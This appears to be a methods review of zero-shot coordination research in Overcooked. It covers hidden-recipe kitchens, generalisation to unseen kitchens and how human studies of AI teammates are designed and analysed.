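There are three types of hidden-recipe kitchen, each with a simple and a more complex map. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, one chef sees the indicator and the other has to cook. The first chef can press a button that briefly shows the recipe to the second, but the team loses points each time. This signal is "grounded" because it means the same thing whoever presses the button. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing their own signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter, but a stranger wouldn't know what the ingredient means.

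The Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens have no button, but the game shows the chefs when a delivery was correct. Two strangers can use this feedback to agree on a code while they play. If one chef stands on the left, the other cooks onion soup, and the delivery is marked correct, both can treat "left" as "onion" from then on. No fixed habit works with every partner, because another pair might settle on the opposite code.

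The Demo Cook kitchens have no button and no feedback. The chef who knows the recipe has to show it by starting to cook, and the other chef has to infer the recipe from the first ingredient in the pot.

### What the hidden-recipe scores show

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. One was Other-Play, which swaps the labels of the two ingredients at random for each agent during training. A code such as "a step to the left means onions" then stops working, so agents have to look for one that doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. The table gives the cross-play scores and, for comparison, the scores self-play agents got when paired with their own copies.

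| Kitchen | Self-play with itself | Self-play, cross-play | State-augmented, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
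| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In Grounded Coordination Simple, self-play agents scored 154 points with themselves and −55 with partners they hadn't trained with. If they lost few points by pressing the button, −55 means they delivered nearly three more wrong dishes than right ones per game. The standard deviation across pairings was 124 points, so some pairs probably happened to use the same code while others misread each other's signals throughout.

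Fictitious Co-Play scored 64 with itself and 46 in cross-play in the same kitchen. It lost little when the partner changed, but it was much worse at the task than a matched self-play pair.

Unlike the results from the original kitchens, these compare an agent trained with varied partners to one trained on varied situations. Fictitious Co-Play beat state-augmented self-play when paired with strangers in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time kitchens, but in two of them it averaged only 6 points, barely better than doing nothing. The 46 points in the first kitchen are the best evidence that training with varied partners helped in a way that training on varied situations did not. Even there, the training population included weaker copies of the agent's partners, so the range of skill could explain part of the result.

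Results from the Demo Cook kitchens favour the other explanation. In Demo Cook Simple, state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 points, closing more than half the gap to the self-play score of 172. An agent that often starts from a half-filled pot during training probably learns to add the matching ingredient, whoever filled the pot. A coverage control is therefore still needed when the recipe is hidden, at least in this type of kitchen.

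The low Fictitious Co-Play scores don't show that partner variety is useless in the Demo Cook kitchens. The agent scored only 22 with a copy of itself in Demo Cook Simple, so it had hardly learned to cook there. Gessler and colleagues also point out that the population of training partners was small. It contained three saved copies from each of eight self-play runs, a quarter as many partners as in Strouse and colleagues' original version.

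Self-play runs beyond the first eight added only a little in the original kitchens, but they may matter more when players can invent signals. Suppose a chef can place an item on any of five counters, and each pair of agents uses one counter to signal the first recipe and a different one to signal the second. That gives 5 × 4 = 20 possible codes, and eight runs can cover at most eight of them.

Building the population from self-play agents also creates a problem. Pressing the button loses points, so these agents learn to communicate without it, and many may never learn what it means. An agent that trains with them has little reason to press it, even though it is the one signal that every partner could learn to read in the same way. A population with 20 private codes and no partner that understands the button would be varied, but it would prepare an agent poorly for working with a stranger.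 Researchers should therefore check how many partners respond to the button before testing a diversity objective in these kitchens.

CoGrid's *Overcooked V2* is a separate implementation with seven of these kitchens. Its training rewards penalise incorrect actions, so its scores may not be comparable with the ones above.

### Kitchens the agent has never seen

Several groups have trained agents across thousands of kitchens or more, as Carroll and colleagues proposed, and then tested them in other kitchens. Their results are easy to misread because an agent trained in one kitchen may lack the skills to work in another.

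*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent trained on only one map may learn to move to the third square from the left and interact, instead of learning to find the onions. If the onions are somewhere else in a new kitchen, the agent will score nothing with any partner, so its low score there doesn't measure how well it cooperates.

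Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) show the size of this problem in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. They trained agents on computer-generated kitchens and tested them in the five original ones, which the agents had not seen. They tried four ways of generating the training kitchens. The simplest placed objects at random. The most successful, PAIRED, used a second learning program to design kitchens that suited the agent's current ability.

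The best agent averaged 13 points in the original kitchens, less than one soup per game. An agent with the same kind of network, but trained in those kitchens, averaged 217 points, or almost 11 soups. Both agents played with copies of themselves, so unfamiliar partners did not cause the difference. The best agent had some success in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages but failed in more complex kitchens such as Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

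The training kitchens caused part of the difficulty. About a quarter of the randomly generated ones were impossible, for example because a chef could not reach something essential, and many others required long, inefficient routes. Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept these because they wanted the training method to find useful kitchens by itself. A researcher who only wants to compare partner populations doesn't need the method to do this and should remove the impossible kitchens first.

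Ruhdorfer and colleagues also paired their best agent with new partners from Fictitious Co-Play and MEP populations. It often did only slightly better than an agent that acted at random. But it could hardly make soup with a copy of itself, so we can't tell from these results whether it was bad at adapting to partners. It succeeded only in the two kitchens where even ordinary self-play agents work well with new partners.

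### Does training in many kitchens replace varied partners?

Jha and colleagues got much better results from the same general idea, which they call cross-environment cooperation. One agent trains by self-play in a kitchen that changes from game to game. They first tried it in a simple game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, each equally far from both players. The players lose 1 point every step and gain 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares.

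One self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another may learn the reverse. If red comes from the first pair and blue from the second, both head for the same square. Ordinary self-play agents failed with new partners for this reason. Fictitious Co-Play agents coped with new partners but failed when the starting positions and green squares moved.

The cross-environment agent trained only with copies of itself, on random positions that excluded the original arrangement. With new partners in that arrangement, it scored 0.931 of the maximum. A perfect player would score 0.955, because it loses 3 points over the three steps it needs to reach its square, then gains a net 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of 200.

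For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, scatters the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and sometimes rotates the map. It can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They trained every method for 3 billion steps and kept the five original kitchens out of the cross-environment agents' training. In those kitchens, the cross-environment agents still had higher average cross-play scores than agents from self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which had all trained there. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens.

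The first result is evidence against a simple diversity claim, because the agent without varied partners did better in kitchens that were new to it but familiar to its rivals. The 100 zeros are much less informative, because they show that agents trained in one kitchen cannot work in another, which would be true no matter how varied their partners had been.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Prolific, half for Counter Circuit and half for the Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order, and each game used an agent from a different training run. One cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, but its teams scored significantly higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents. Teams with E3T agents scored higher still. However, people rated the cross-environment agents as better partners, and they collided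 less often with the one that had not trained in the test kitchens.

Some participants played with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen. These agents could not cooperate in the new kitchen, and people rated them the most frustrating of all. The ratings accurately describe the experience, but they can't be used to judge the partners those agents trained with.

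It is unclear how far the cross-environment agents generalise. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained them and tested them in 32 other kitchens, made partly by mirroring, rotating and narrowing simple square maps. The agents averaged 0.46 points, compared with 20 for the best agent from the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge. This is probably because the training generator reuses the walls of the original five kitchens. The agents had therefore trained on the general shapes of those kitchens, though not their exact arrangements. The 100 generated kitchens came from the same generator, so they were even closer to what the agents had practised.

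A "new kitchen" can therefore be anything from a familiar layout with relocated pots to an unfamiliar room. A paper needs to say how its test kitchens differ from the training ones, and it helps if some test kitchens come from a generator that none of the compared agents trained with.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent using both new kitchens and a population of partners. The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens of 7 by 5 squares, removed duplicates and used a path-finding program to check that each could be solved. The partners were up to eight earlier versions of the agent. Training favoured the combinations of partner and kitchen in which the agent had scored worst.

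When paired with a human proxy in five unseen kitchens, this agent outscored agents trained with three other methods of choosing kitchens. The researchers then tested the same methods with 20 local students. Teams with the new agent scored highest in four kitchens but not in the hardest.

That exception matters because, according to You and colleagues, the easier test kitchens let players work independently in separate areas, while the harder ones require them to coordinate without colliding. The agent may have led mainly because it was better at navigating and doing its own share of the work. The researchers also concede that earlier versions of one agent do not provide diverse strategies. Their study supports a method for choosing kitchens and partners by difficulty, but it doesn't test whether variety among partners helps.

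### A two-by-two test

To find out why an agent fails in a new kitchen with a new partner, a researcher can vary the kitchen and the partner separately. This gives four combinations, with a familiar or new kitchen and a familiar or new partner.

| | Familiar partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kitchen** | Shows whether the agent learned the task | Shows what a change of partner costs |
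| **New kitchen** | Shows what a change of kitchen costs | Shows the effect of both changes together |

A copy of the agent can serve as the familiar partner. The lower-left combination, a new kitchen with a familiar partner, is the most useful because it shows whether the agent can work in the new kitchen before a stranger is involved. Papers that report only the right-hand column omit this test.

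Suppose a researcher compares two agents, one trained in a single kitchen with varied partners and the other in many kitchens with copies of itself. The scores below are invented.

| Agent | Familiar kitchen, copy | Familiar kitchen, new partner | New kitchen, copy | New kitchen, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kitchen, varied partners | 200 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Many kitchens, no varied partners | 180 | 120 | 150 | 100 |

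In the last column, the second agent scores five soups more with strangers than the first agent does. The first agent also scores zero with a copy of itself, so it cannot work in that kitchen at all. The gap is therefore not proof that varied kitchens teach cooperation better than varied partners, though a paper could easily present it that way. In the familiar kitchen, where both agents can cook, the first earns 40 points more than the second with a new partner. It keeps 80 percent of its score when the partner changes, while the second keeps 67 percent.

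A researcher can exclude such cases by setting a minimum score for the lower-left combination in advance, such as halfway between the kitchen's floor and ceiling. If an agent scores below that minimum, its score with new partners in that kitchen should not count for or against a diversity claim. By this standard, the average of 13 points in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge is too low to compare partners.

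A copy of the agent can also be a poor partner in a new kitchen. If both copies keep heading for the same pot, the team may score nothing even though either could have cooked alone. In kitchens where one chef can do every job, the solo score used for the floor will show whether the agent can cook there.

The test partner also has to know the new kitchen. If an agent and an unfamiliar partner, both trained in other kitchens, score zero together, either or both could be at fault. It is better to train the test partners in the new kitchen and report the agent's normalised score with them.

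The two-by-two test explains an agent's failure, but it doesn't control for differences in training between agents. A fair test of a diversity claim in new kitchens needs two agents trained on the same kitchens for the same number of steps, one with the varied population and one without. Cross-Environment Co-Play, the 2026 method that supplied the CECP population, varies kitchens and partners together during training, so it needs this comparison.

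### Finding kitchens where the partner matters

Most randomly generated kitchens are a poor test of cooperation because they are either easy for one chef or slow for everyone. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to search for useful ones. A neural network trained on hand-made kitchens proposed new maps, and a second program changed each map as little as possible to make it solvable. A search program then looked for maps that led to different kinds of teamwork.

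The search for failures simulated two robots in each kitchen, each paired with the same simulated person. One robot had to guess the person's next job from their movements, and the other was told what it was. The search favoured kitchens where the informed robot did much better, because a large difference means that the other robot lost points by misreading its partner. If the pots are simply far from the onions, both robots are slow and the difference is small.

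In one of the kitchens they found, the simulated person picked up an onion just as the robot filled the last pot. The person then went to the pot to wait and blocked the robot's way. In another, the two got stuck in a narrow corridor, and the robot misread the person's random attempts to get free as a plan to fetch an onion.

The same approach could help test diversity claims. A researcher could search for kitchens where a best response scores well with a test partner but an ordinary self-play agent scores badly. The search should use agents left out of the final comparison, since a kitchen picked because one method fails there would be unfair to that method.

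Fontaine and colleagues required both players to be able to reach all the key objects, which rules out kitchens like Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish the task alone. A search for such kitchens would need to replace this requirement with a check that the two players can complete a soup together.

The results also depend on the simulated person. When that person acted at random 10 percent of the time, the correlation between a kitchen's original teamwork measures and the new ones fell to between 0.39 and 0.76, depending on the measure. If a kitchen exposes a failure with one simulated person, researchers should try it with several before using it in a human study.

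### Which of these tests have involved people

Human evidence is strongest for the kitchens that are closest to the original five, and there is none yet for hidden recipes.

| Source | People | Kitchens they played |
|---|---|---|
| Gessler and colleagues, OvercookedV2 | None | – |
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues, Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | None | – |
| Jha and colleagues, cross-environment cooperation | 80 | Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring |
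| You and colleagues, automatic curriculum design | 20 | Five kitchens unseen in training |
| Fontaine and colleagues, generated kitchens | 27 | 12 generated kitchens |

Jha and colleagues did not test people in their 100 generated kitchens, so their human results don't cover the kitchens where Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. Fontaine and colleagues used the same robot in all 12 kitchens to compare kitchens, not training methods. People and the robot shared the work less evenly in the kitchens selected for uneven work, by two of three measures. They were also active at the same time more often in the kitchens selected for smooth teamwork. Both findings matched the simulations. But the time they spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way. A traffic jam between simulated players may therefore disappear when a person replaces one of them.

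Gessler and colleagues provide an interface for human players in OvercookedV2 but leave a human study to future work. Cross-play could underestimate how well agents would coordinate with people in these kitchens. Most people would probably take an onion left on the counter as a request for onion soup, whereas two agents trained separately don't share that assumption. Cross-play could also overestimate how well an agent would coordinate with people if its private code uses that onion to mean the other soup. A pilot with a few people in Grounded Coordination Simple, recording which signals they try and whether they press the button, would show which signals a training population needs to include.

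## How the human studies are set up

A pilot can show which signals people try, but testing a diversity claim requires a larger study in which people play with agents from at least two training methods. Published studies differ in who played, how many agents each person played with, how long the games lasted and how many separately trained agents were used for each method. Any of these choices can change which method looks better.

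The table compares five studies, starting with those by Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made new training partners by blending the policies of existing ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents trained with partners generated by GAMMA. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that estimates its partner's strategy during a game and adjusts its own play. Each person plays with every agent compared in a within-participant design, and with only one in a between-participant design.

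| Study | Year | People and source | Design | Kitchens | Games with each agent | Game length | Training runs per method used with people | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2019 | 60, Mechanical Turk | Between | Five original, fixed order | 5 | 400 steps, 1 minute | Not stated | Score |
| Strouse and colleagues | 2021 | 114, Prolific | Within | Five original, random order | About 4 | 300 steps, 1 minute | Not stated | Score, preference, movement, pot use |
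| Lou and colleagues | 2023 | 15, source not stated | Probably within | Five original | 8 rounds per kitchen, split between agents not stated | 1 minute | Not stated | Score, adaptiveness rating, preference |
| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | 80, Prolific | Within | Counter Circuit and a two-soup version of it | 1 | 1 minute | 5 | Score, ratings |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 2025 | 119, Prolific and CloudResearch | Within for agents, between for kitchens | One of three modified kitchens | 1 | 2,400 steps, 4 minutes | Not given in the main text | Score, workload, fluency, trust, coordination, satisfaction |

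All five studies paired one person with one agent, whereas *Beyond Partner Diversity* put two people and one agent in the same kitchen. Its 30 participants played 90 recorded games, an average of six each. Three-member teams like these test whether an agent can work with people who are also coordinating with each other. But two people can compensate for a poor agent, which makes the agent's contribution harder to see. The two people also share a score, so the study has fewer independent results than 30 participants would suggest.

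### One agent per person or several

Carroll and colleagues paired each participant with only one of three agents, so nobody could carry a habit learned with one agent into a game with another. Participants also had five games to get used to their agent's style.

The drawback is that the groups may differ in skill. An even split would put 20 people in each group. Suppose skilled players earn 40 points more than beginners on average, and one group has ten skilled players while another has six. The first group will average 8 points more even if the agents are equally good.

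Strouse and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person play with several agents and comparing the results within each person. They could also ask people which of two agents they preferred, which is impossible when each person has met only one. The drawbacks are carryover between agents and a longer session. Playing with all five agents in all five kitchens would have taken 25 games. Instead, the researchers drew four agents at random for each kitchen, for a total of 20 games per person. Sessions averaged 31 minutes.

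The TALENTS study kept its sessions to about half an hour by having each person play with all three agents in only one kitchen. This still compares the agents within each person. But if the agents' ranking differs between kitchens, the cause could be the kitchen or the people who played there.

A within-participant design controls for differences between players only in comparisons between agents that the same people played with. In Lou and colleagues' study, participants played with PECAN and MEP agents. The researchers reused human scores from the earlier MEP study for self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi, arguing that the test procedure was the same. PECAN's lead over those four agents could therefore partly reflect more skilled players. People played with MEP agents in both studies, so comparing the two MEP scores would give a rough idea of how much the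 groups differed.

Scores can shift a lot between groups. The appendix to Liang and colleagues' paper includes an earlier set of human results, marked as outdated. In Counter Circuit, the GAMMA agent built from a Fictitious Co-Play population averaged 78 points in the earlier set and 58 in the final one, a difference of one soup. That agent went from about five points ahead of the GAMMA agent trained on human recordings to about two points behind. Five other agents also scored lower in the final set. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the agents, the participants or something else had changed.

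The number of kitchens involves a similar trade-off, because each extra kitchen leaves people less time to play more games with each agent. Liang and colleagues focused on two complex kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the CoMeDi agent and an agent trained with an imitator of human play were nearly tied, averaging 57 and 54 points. In the version with both onion and tomato soup, the CoMeDi agent averaged 27 and the other agent averaged 85. CoMeDi's training population had never learned to use tomatoes, so its agent hadn't either. A study in Counter Circuit alone would have missed this difference.

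### Short games and long games

One-minute games show how two players work together before either has had much time to adapt, and they let each person play with many agents. But a large part of the minute passes before the first soup is ready. Strouse and colleagues paid 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which works out at just over three soups per game. With so few soups, a slow start can easily decide the result.

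Suppose one agent's team delivers its first soup at step 55 and another every 80 steps after that. A second agent spends longer working out what its partner is doing. Its team delivers its first soup at step 140 and another every 60 steps after that.

| Game length | Soups with the quick starter | Soups with the slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 4 | 3 |
| 400 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 2,400 steps | 30 | 38 |

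The first agent wins at the game length Strouse and colleagues used, the two tie at Carroll and colleagues' length, and the second wins easily at the length used for TALENTS. Each result is correct for its game length. A long game makes sense for TALENTS because the agent updates its estimate of the partner throughout play, but its advantage in long games may not carry over to one-minute games.

Long games also give people time to adapt. A person may learn to work around an agent that always takes the same route, as participants in the COLE study did with MEP. The final score then reflects the person's adjustment as well as the agent's. If researchers record when each soup is delivered, they can report the first and last minutes separately.

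Game speed also affects the share of steps on which people act. The game ran at about 6.7 steps per second in Carroll and colleagues' study, 5 in Strouse and colleagues' and 10 in the TALENTS study. According to the TALENTS paper, people typically take only three or four actions per second. At 6.7 steps per second, they would act on about half the steps, which fits the large share of "do nothing" actions in Carroll and colleagues' recordings.

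An agent can act on every step, so a faster game lets it do more of the work and favours agents that are good at working alone. The TALENTS researchers slowed all their agents to roughly human speed, which they acknowledge may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead. The slowdown also means that the agents did not behave with people exactly as they had in simulation.

### Who takes part

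Researchers can recruit many people quickly through websites such as Prolific and set entry requirements. Strouse and colleagues accepted only US residents who had completed at least 20 earlier studies with an approval rate of at least 95 percent. Students are easier to test in person, where a researcher can check that they understand the task. Lou and colleagues instructed participants to adjust their seat and distance from the screen, so that study probably took place in a lab.

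Where participants were recruited is a poor guide to how well they play, though crowdworkers and students may differ in game skill. About half of the crowdworkers in Liang and colleagues' study described themselves as Overcooked novices, and just over half of the students in the COLE study had never played the commercial game. The two studies measured experience differently, so these figures can't show which group was better.

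Participants' skill can affect the ranking of agents as well as their scores. An agent that trained with weak partners should have its largest advantage with beginners, and might lose it with experienced players. Researchers could measure each person's skill with a short solo game before the main study, then report results separately for weaker and stronger players.

Lou and colleagues paid every participant 100 yuan and gave the five best players another 100. Paying for performance encourages people to take the game seriously, but may also lead them to do a poor agent's work themselves, which would narrow the gap between agents.

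### Tutorials, hidden identities, lag and exclusions

Without a tutorial, a person's first game measures how quickly they learn the controls as well as how well the agent cooperates. Strouse and colleagues had participants practise alone, and Lou and colleagues had theirs practise with a dummy agent in a demonstration kitchen. An advantage of solo practice is that people can't learn a partner's habits before the comparison begins.

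Participants should not know which method produced each agent, since they might rate the new one more kindly. Strouse and colleagues used on-screen labels such as "Partner A" and "Partner B". Whether to tell participants that their partner is an AI is a separate choice. Carroll and colleagues told participants they would play with AI agents, and many then watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. The researchers suspected that these participants were testing the agent's limits.

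Lag can make a responsive agent look clumsy. If a person's key press takes effect late, the two chefs may collide even though the agent reacted correctly to what it saw. An agent that depends on precise timing will lose more points than one that leaves its partner plenty of room. A larger network may also respond more slowly, which disadvantages its method for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The papers by Carroll et al., Strouse et al. and Liang et al. don't report how long the delays were. Researchers could log the delays in every game to check that they were similar for all agents.

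Excluding games can decide whether a result is significant. Carroll and colleagues looked through the recordings and removed 41 games that were incomplete, inactive or uncooperative. With these games removed, the agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than self-play ($p = 0.01$). With them included, the difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.06$).

Removing people who refuse to play is reasonable, but a frustrating agent may cause some refusals, and deleting those games would hide one of the agent's faults. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing the exclusion rule before the study, having someone apply it without knowing which agent was playing, and reporting the results with and without the excluded games.

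The TALENTS study seems to have excluded many participants. The researchers removed games by inactive players and survey answers from people who failed questions designed to catch inattention. The paper's statistics suggest how many remained. For a standard analysis with three agents and three kitchens, the residual degrees of freedom are

$$2(N - 3)$$

where $N$ is the number of people with complete data. The paper reports 166 for the score and 122 for the ratings of fluency and trust, which implies 86 and 64 people out of 119. If that is right, nearly half of the participants are missing from the ratings comparison.

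### Why one trained agent cannot represent a method

A study that uses one agent from each method can show that one agent is better than another, but not that its method is better, because the random starting values, or seeds, may have given the winner an unusually good run.

Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose $K$ training runs represent each of two methods and $n$ people play with agents from both. The variance of the measured difference is roughly

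$$\frac{2\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between training runs, and $\sigma_p$ covers the variation between people and between games. Adding participants shrinks only the second term, so reducing the first requires more training runs.

Suppose the two methods are equally good and their scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, or one soup. Even with unlimited participants, a study with one run per method has a 48 percent chance of finding a gap of at least one soup. The chance falls to 11 percent with five runs per method and about 3 percent with ten. The gap would be statistically significant in every case if the test ignored variation between training runs.

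Strouse and colleagues' test had this limitation, because it accounted for differences between people but not between training runs. In their simulations with the human proxy, however, the standard deviation across five Fictitious Co-Play runs was only 0.5 deliveries, so luck in training is very unlikely to explain the method's lead of about six deliveries over agents trained only with finished partners. But these figures are averages over five kitchens, and runs could differ more in a single kitchen if one learns to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise.

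The remedy is to train several agents with each method and pick one at random for each participant. Liang and colleagues trained five per method and drew one at random for each game. If all 80 participants played with an agent from every method, each agent would have played with about 16 people. This required more computing time, about a day per agent, but no extra participants.

Each run used to test a diversity objective has to start with a new partner population, because the objective acts on the population. Drawing from several final agents is not enough if they all learned from the same partners. For Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues downloaded the CoMeDi population that Sarkar and colleagues had published, so all five of their CoMeDi agents trained with the same eight partners or with a model of those partners' play. If that population happened to be unusually good or bad, all five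 agents would share the effect.

In practice, the researcher can do the following:

1. Repeat the whole training process at least five times for each method, including the partner population.
2. Assign the runs to participants at random, with each run meeting about the same number of people.
3. Record which run played each game, and plot the average score for every run.
4. Include the training run in the statistical analysis as a source of variation, alongside the participant.

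Testing only the best run of each method, chosen in simulation, is fair only if every method has the same number of runs to choose from. If the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, the best of five runs will on average score about 23 points above the method's mean, an advantage of more than one soup over an equally good baseline with only one run.

The simulated tests and the human study should also use the same agents. Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the human study and updated the simulated results, but did not test the new agents with people. This difference may partly explain why the human-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation.

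## Separating the agent's effect from human learning and order

Using several training runs per method makes a result less likely to depend on one lucky agent, but the players also change during a study. Beginners get better at the controls. After a few games with one agent, players also learn its habits, such as which way it walks. They may then play the same way with the next agent, for example by stepping aside for one that would have stepped aside for them. Each of these changes can produce an order effect, which is a change in score or rating caused by when a person played with an agent rather than by the agent itself.

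### A 24-point lead between equal agents

Suppose scores rise by 8 points a game as people learn the controls. Everyone plays three games with agent A and then three with agent B, and the two agents are equally good.

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Score | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 |

Agent A averages 108 points and agent B averages 132. B looks 24 points better, more than one soup is worth, because each of its games comes three games later. Adding participants who play in the same order would make this false lead look more certain. If half of the participants play with B first, both agents average 120.

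A fixed order of kitchens causes a similar problem. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, participants met three agents in random order, but with each agent they played the same sequence of kitchens, starting with Forced Coordination. Forced Coordination scores therefore come from a person's first game with an agent, while scores in the last kitchen come from the third. If a method leads only in Forced Coordination, it may suit that kitchen, or it may be easier to work with at first.

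### How people adjust to an agent

Carroll and colleagues suspected that people's adaptation to their partners had narrowed the lead of the agent trained with a human model. They guessed that adaptation mainly helps self-play agents, whose habits are hard to predict at first. People need to adjust less to an agent trained with a human model, so its score has less to gain. If they were right, the gap between the methods would shrink as people played more games.

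*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Coordination Ring, using agents that Carroll and colleagues had published. When a person tried to pass onions across the counter, the agent froze for about 80 percent of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. Through repeated play, the researchers found that the agent's strategy relied on both chefs walking clockwise and fetching their own onions. A person who played this way with the agent scored 40 points, and the improvement came entirely from the person's change of plan.

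McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, tracked such changes over 20 games. They built a copy of Cramped Room and recruited players on Mechanical Turk. Each person kept the same partner throughout, either a self-play agent or another person. Everyone went through a waiting room, which was simulated for those paired with the agent. The researchers excluded people who were almost completely inactive or who left the page for most of a game.

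| Partner | Recruited | Kept | Team score over 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 29 people | 23 people | No significant change |
| Another person | 20 pairs | 18 pairs | Rose steadily |

Team scores with the agent stayed flat, but people delivered a growing share of the soups. McDonald and Gonzalez think people were still learning, and that team scores didn't reflect this because the agent could do most of the work alone.

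This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, well above what the agent and a person delivered together, so a better human partner could have raised the score. People may also have taken over some of the agent's deliveries, which would change the split of work without adding soups. A small rise might also not show up in a sample of 23 people. The study, which McDonald and Gonzalez present as a demonstration of their software, covers one agent in one kitchen.

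Human pairs don't always improve over a short session either. In the same researchers' second study, people played 30 points of a volleyball game against an agent or another person. Rally length increased little or not at all in either group. However, these players were opponents, so the result is more relevant to learning the game than to learning to cooperate.

Paleja and colleagues also studied repeated play with 50 people in five groups of ten. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens, always with the same type of agent. Between games, players in one group edited the agent's rules, and in another group a program retrained the agent on the player's recent games. The agent stayed the same in the other three groups, one of which had a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

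No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination. In the other kitchen, Optional Collaboration, players can work alone or share ingredients to make more valuable soups, and only the two groups with changing agents improved significantly. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller improvements in the other groups.

A fixed agent also limits what a person can achieve by adapting. In Optional Collaboration, a scripted pair that shared ingredients earned 408 points, and a pair that worked separately earned 306. People who played with the Fictitious Co-Play agent did not score far above 306. They could adapt to the agent, but because it was fixed, they could not teach it to share ingredients.

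When one group improves significantly and the other does not, as in Cramped Room, researchers still need to test the difference between the two rates of improvement directly before concluding that people improve more with human partners than with AI partners. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) draws that conclusion from weaker evidence. In its experiment, a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI teammate. Performance did not change significantly across sessions for human-only teams ($p = 0.079$) or for teams with the supposed AI ($p = 0.061$), and these results are not evidence that one group learned faster.

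### Eight games with each agent

The human study in *CooT* was designed to measure repeated play. The CooT agent chooses actions based on its last five games with a partner, so it can adjust without further training. After a warm-up in a simple kitchen, 36 people played in the Coordination Ring with CooT and three other agents: an MEP agent, an HSP agent, and one that imitated agents trained as best responses to varied partners.

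Each person played eight 200-step games in a row with one agent before moving on to the next, for a total of 32 games. The agents came in random order, and participants could tell them apart only by colour.

| Agent | Average score | Cooperation rating | Adaptivity rating | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitator | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
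| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT's average lead over MEP is about half a soup per game. That average combines the first game, when CooT had no record of its partner, with later games, when both players could have adjusted. The lead could therefore come from a better start, from the agent's adaptation or from the person's.

Tests with simulated partners isolate the agent's adaptation because those partners have fixed habits. The paper reports CooT's average over one, five and ten games, so we can work out the averages for the later games.

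| Kitchen | Game 1 | Games 2–5 | Games 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.3 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

Almost all of the improvement in the Coordination Ring came after a single game, and there was little improvement in Counter Circuit. An agent trained with GAMMA scored 29.8 in its first game in the Coordination Ring, so a study with only one game per agent would have found it tied with CooT there.

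Participants' comments are less reliable for telling which agent adapted. Nine people described CooT as adapting to them, but three said similar things about the imitator, which responds only to the current situation and cannot learn. One of them wrote that it "learns very fast". These three may have credited the agent with improvements that came from their own learning. Including an agent that cannot adapt, as this study did, shows how often participants wrongly report adaptation.

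Other comments, such as "better than first", show that people judged agents against earlier ones. A mediocre agent may get a higher rating after a terrible one than after a good one, even if it plays the same way both times.

### Practice before the scored games

*Beyond Partner Diversity* gave participants unlimited practice time, but people who stop early may still be improving when the scored games begin. It is safer to have everyone practise until they meet a criterion, such as serving at least three soups in each of two consecutive games played alone. The researcher should also cap the practice time and decide in advance what to do with people who never meet the criterion.

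Solo practice, which Sarkar and colleagues used, doesn't teach people to share a kitchen and isn't possible in the Forced Coordination layout. Practising with an agent solves both problems but may teach habits that suit some of the test agents better than others.

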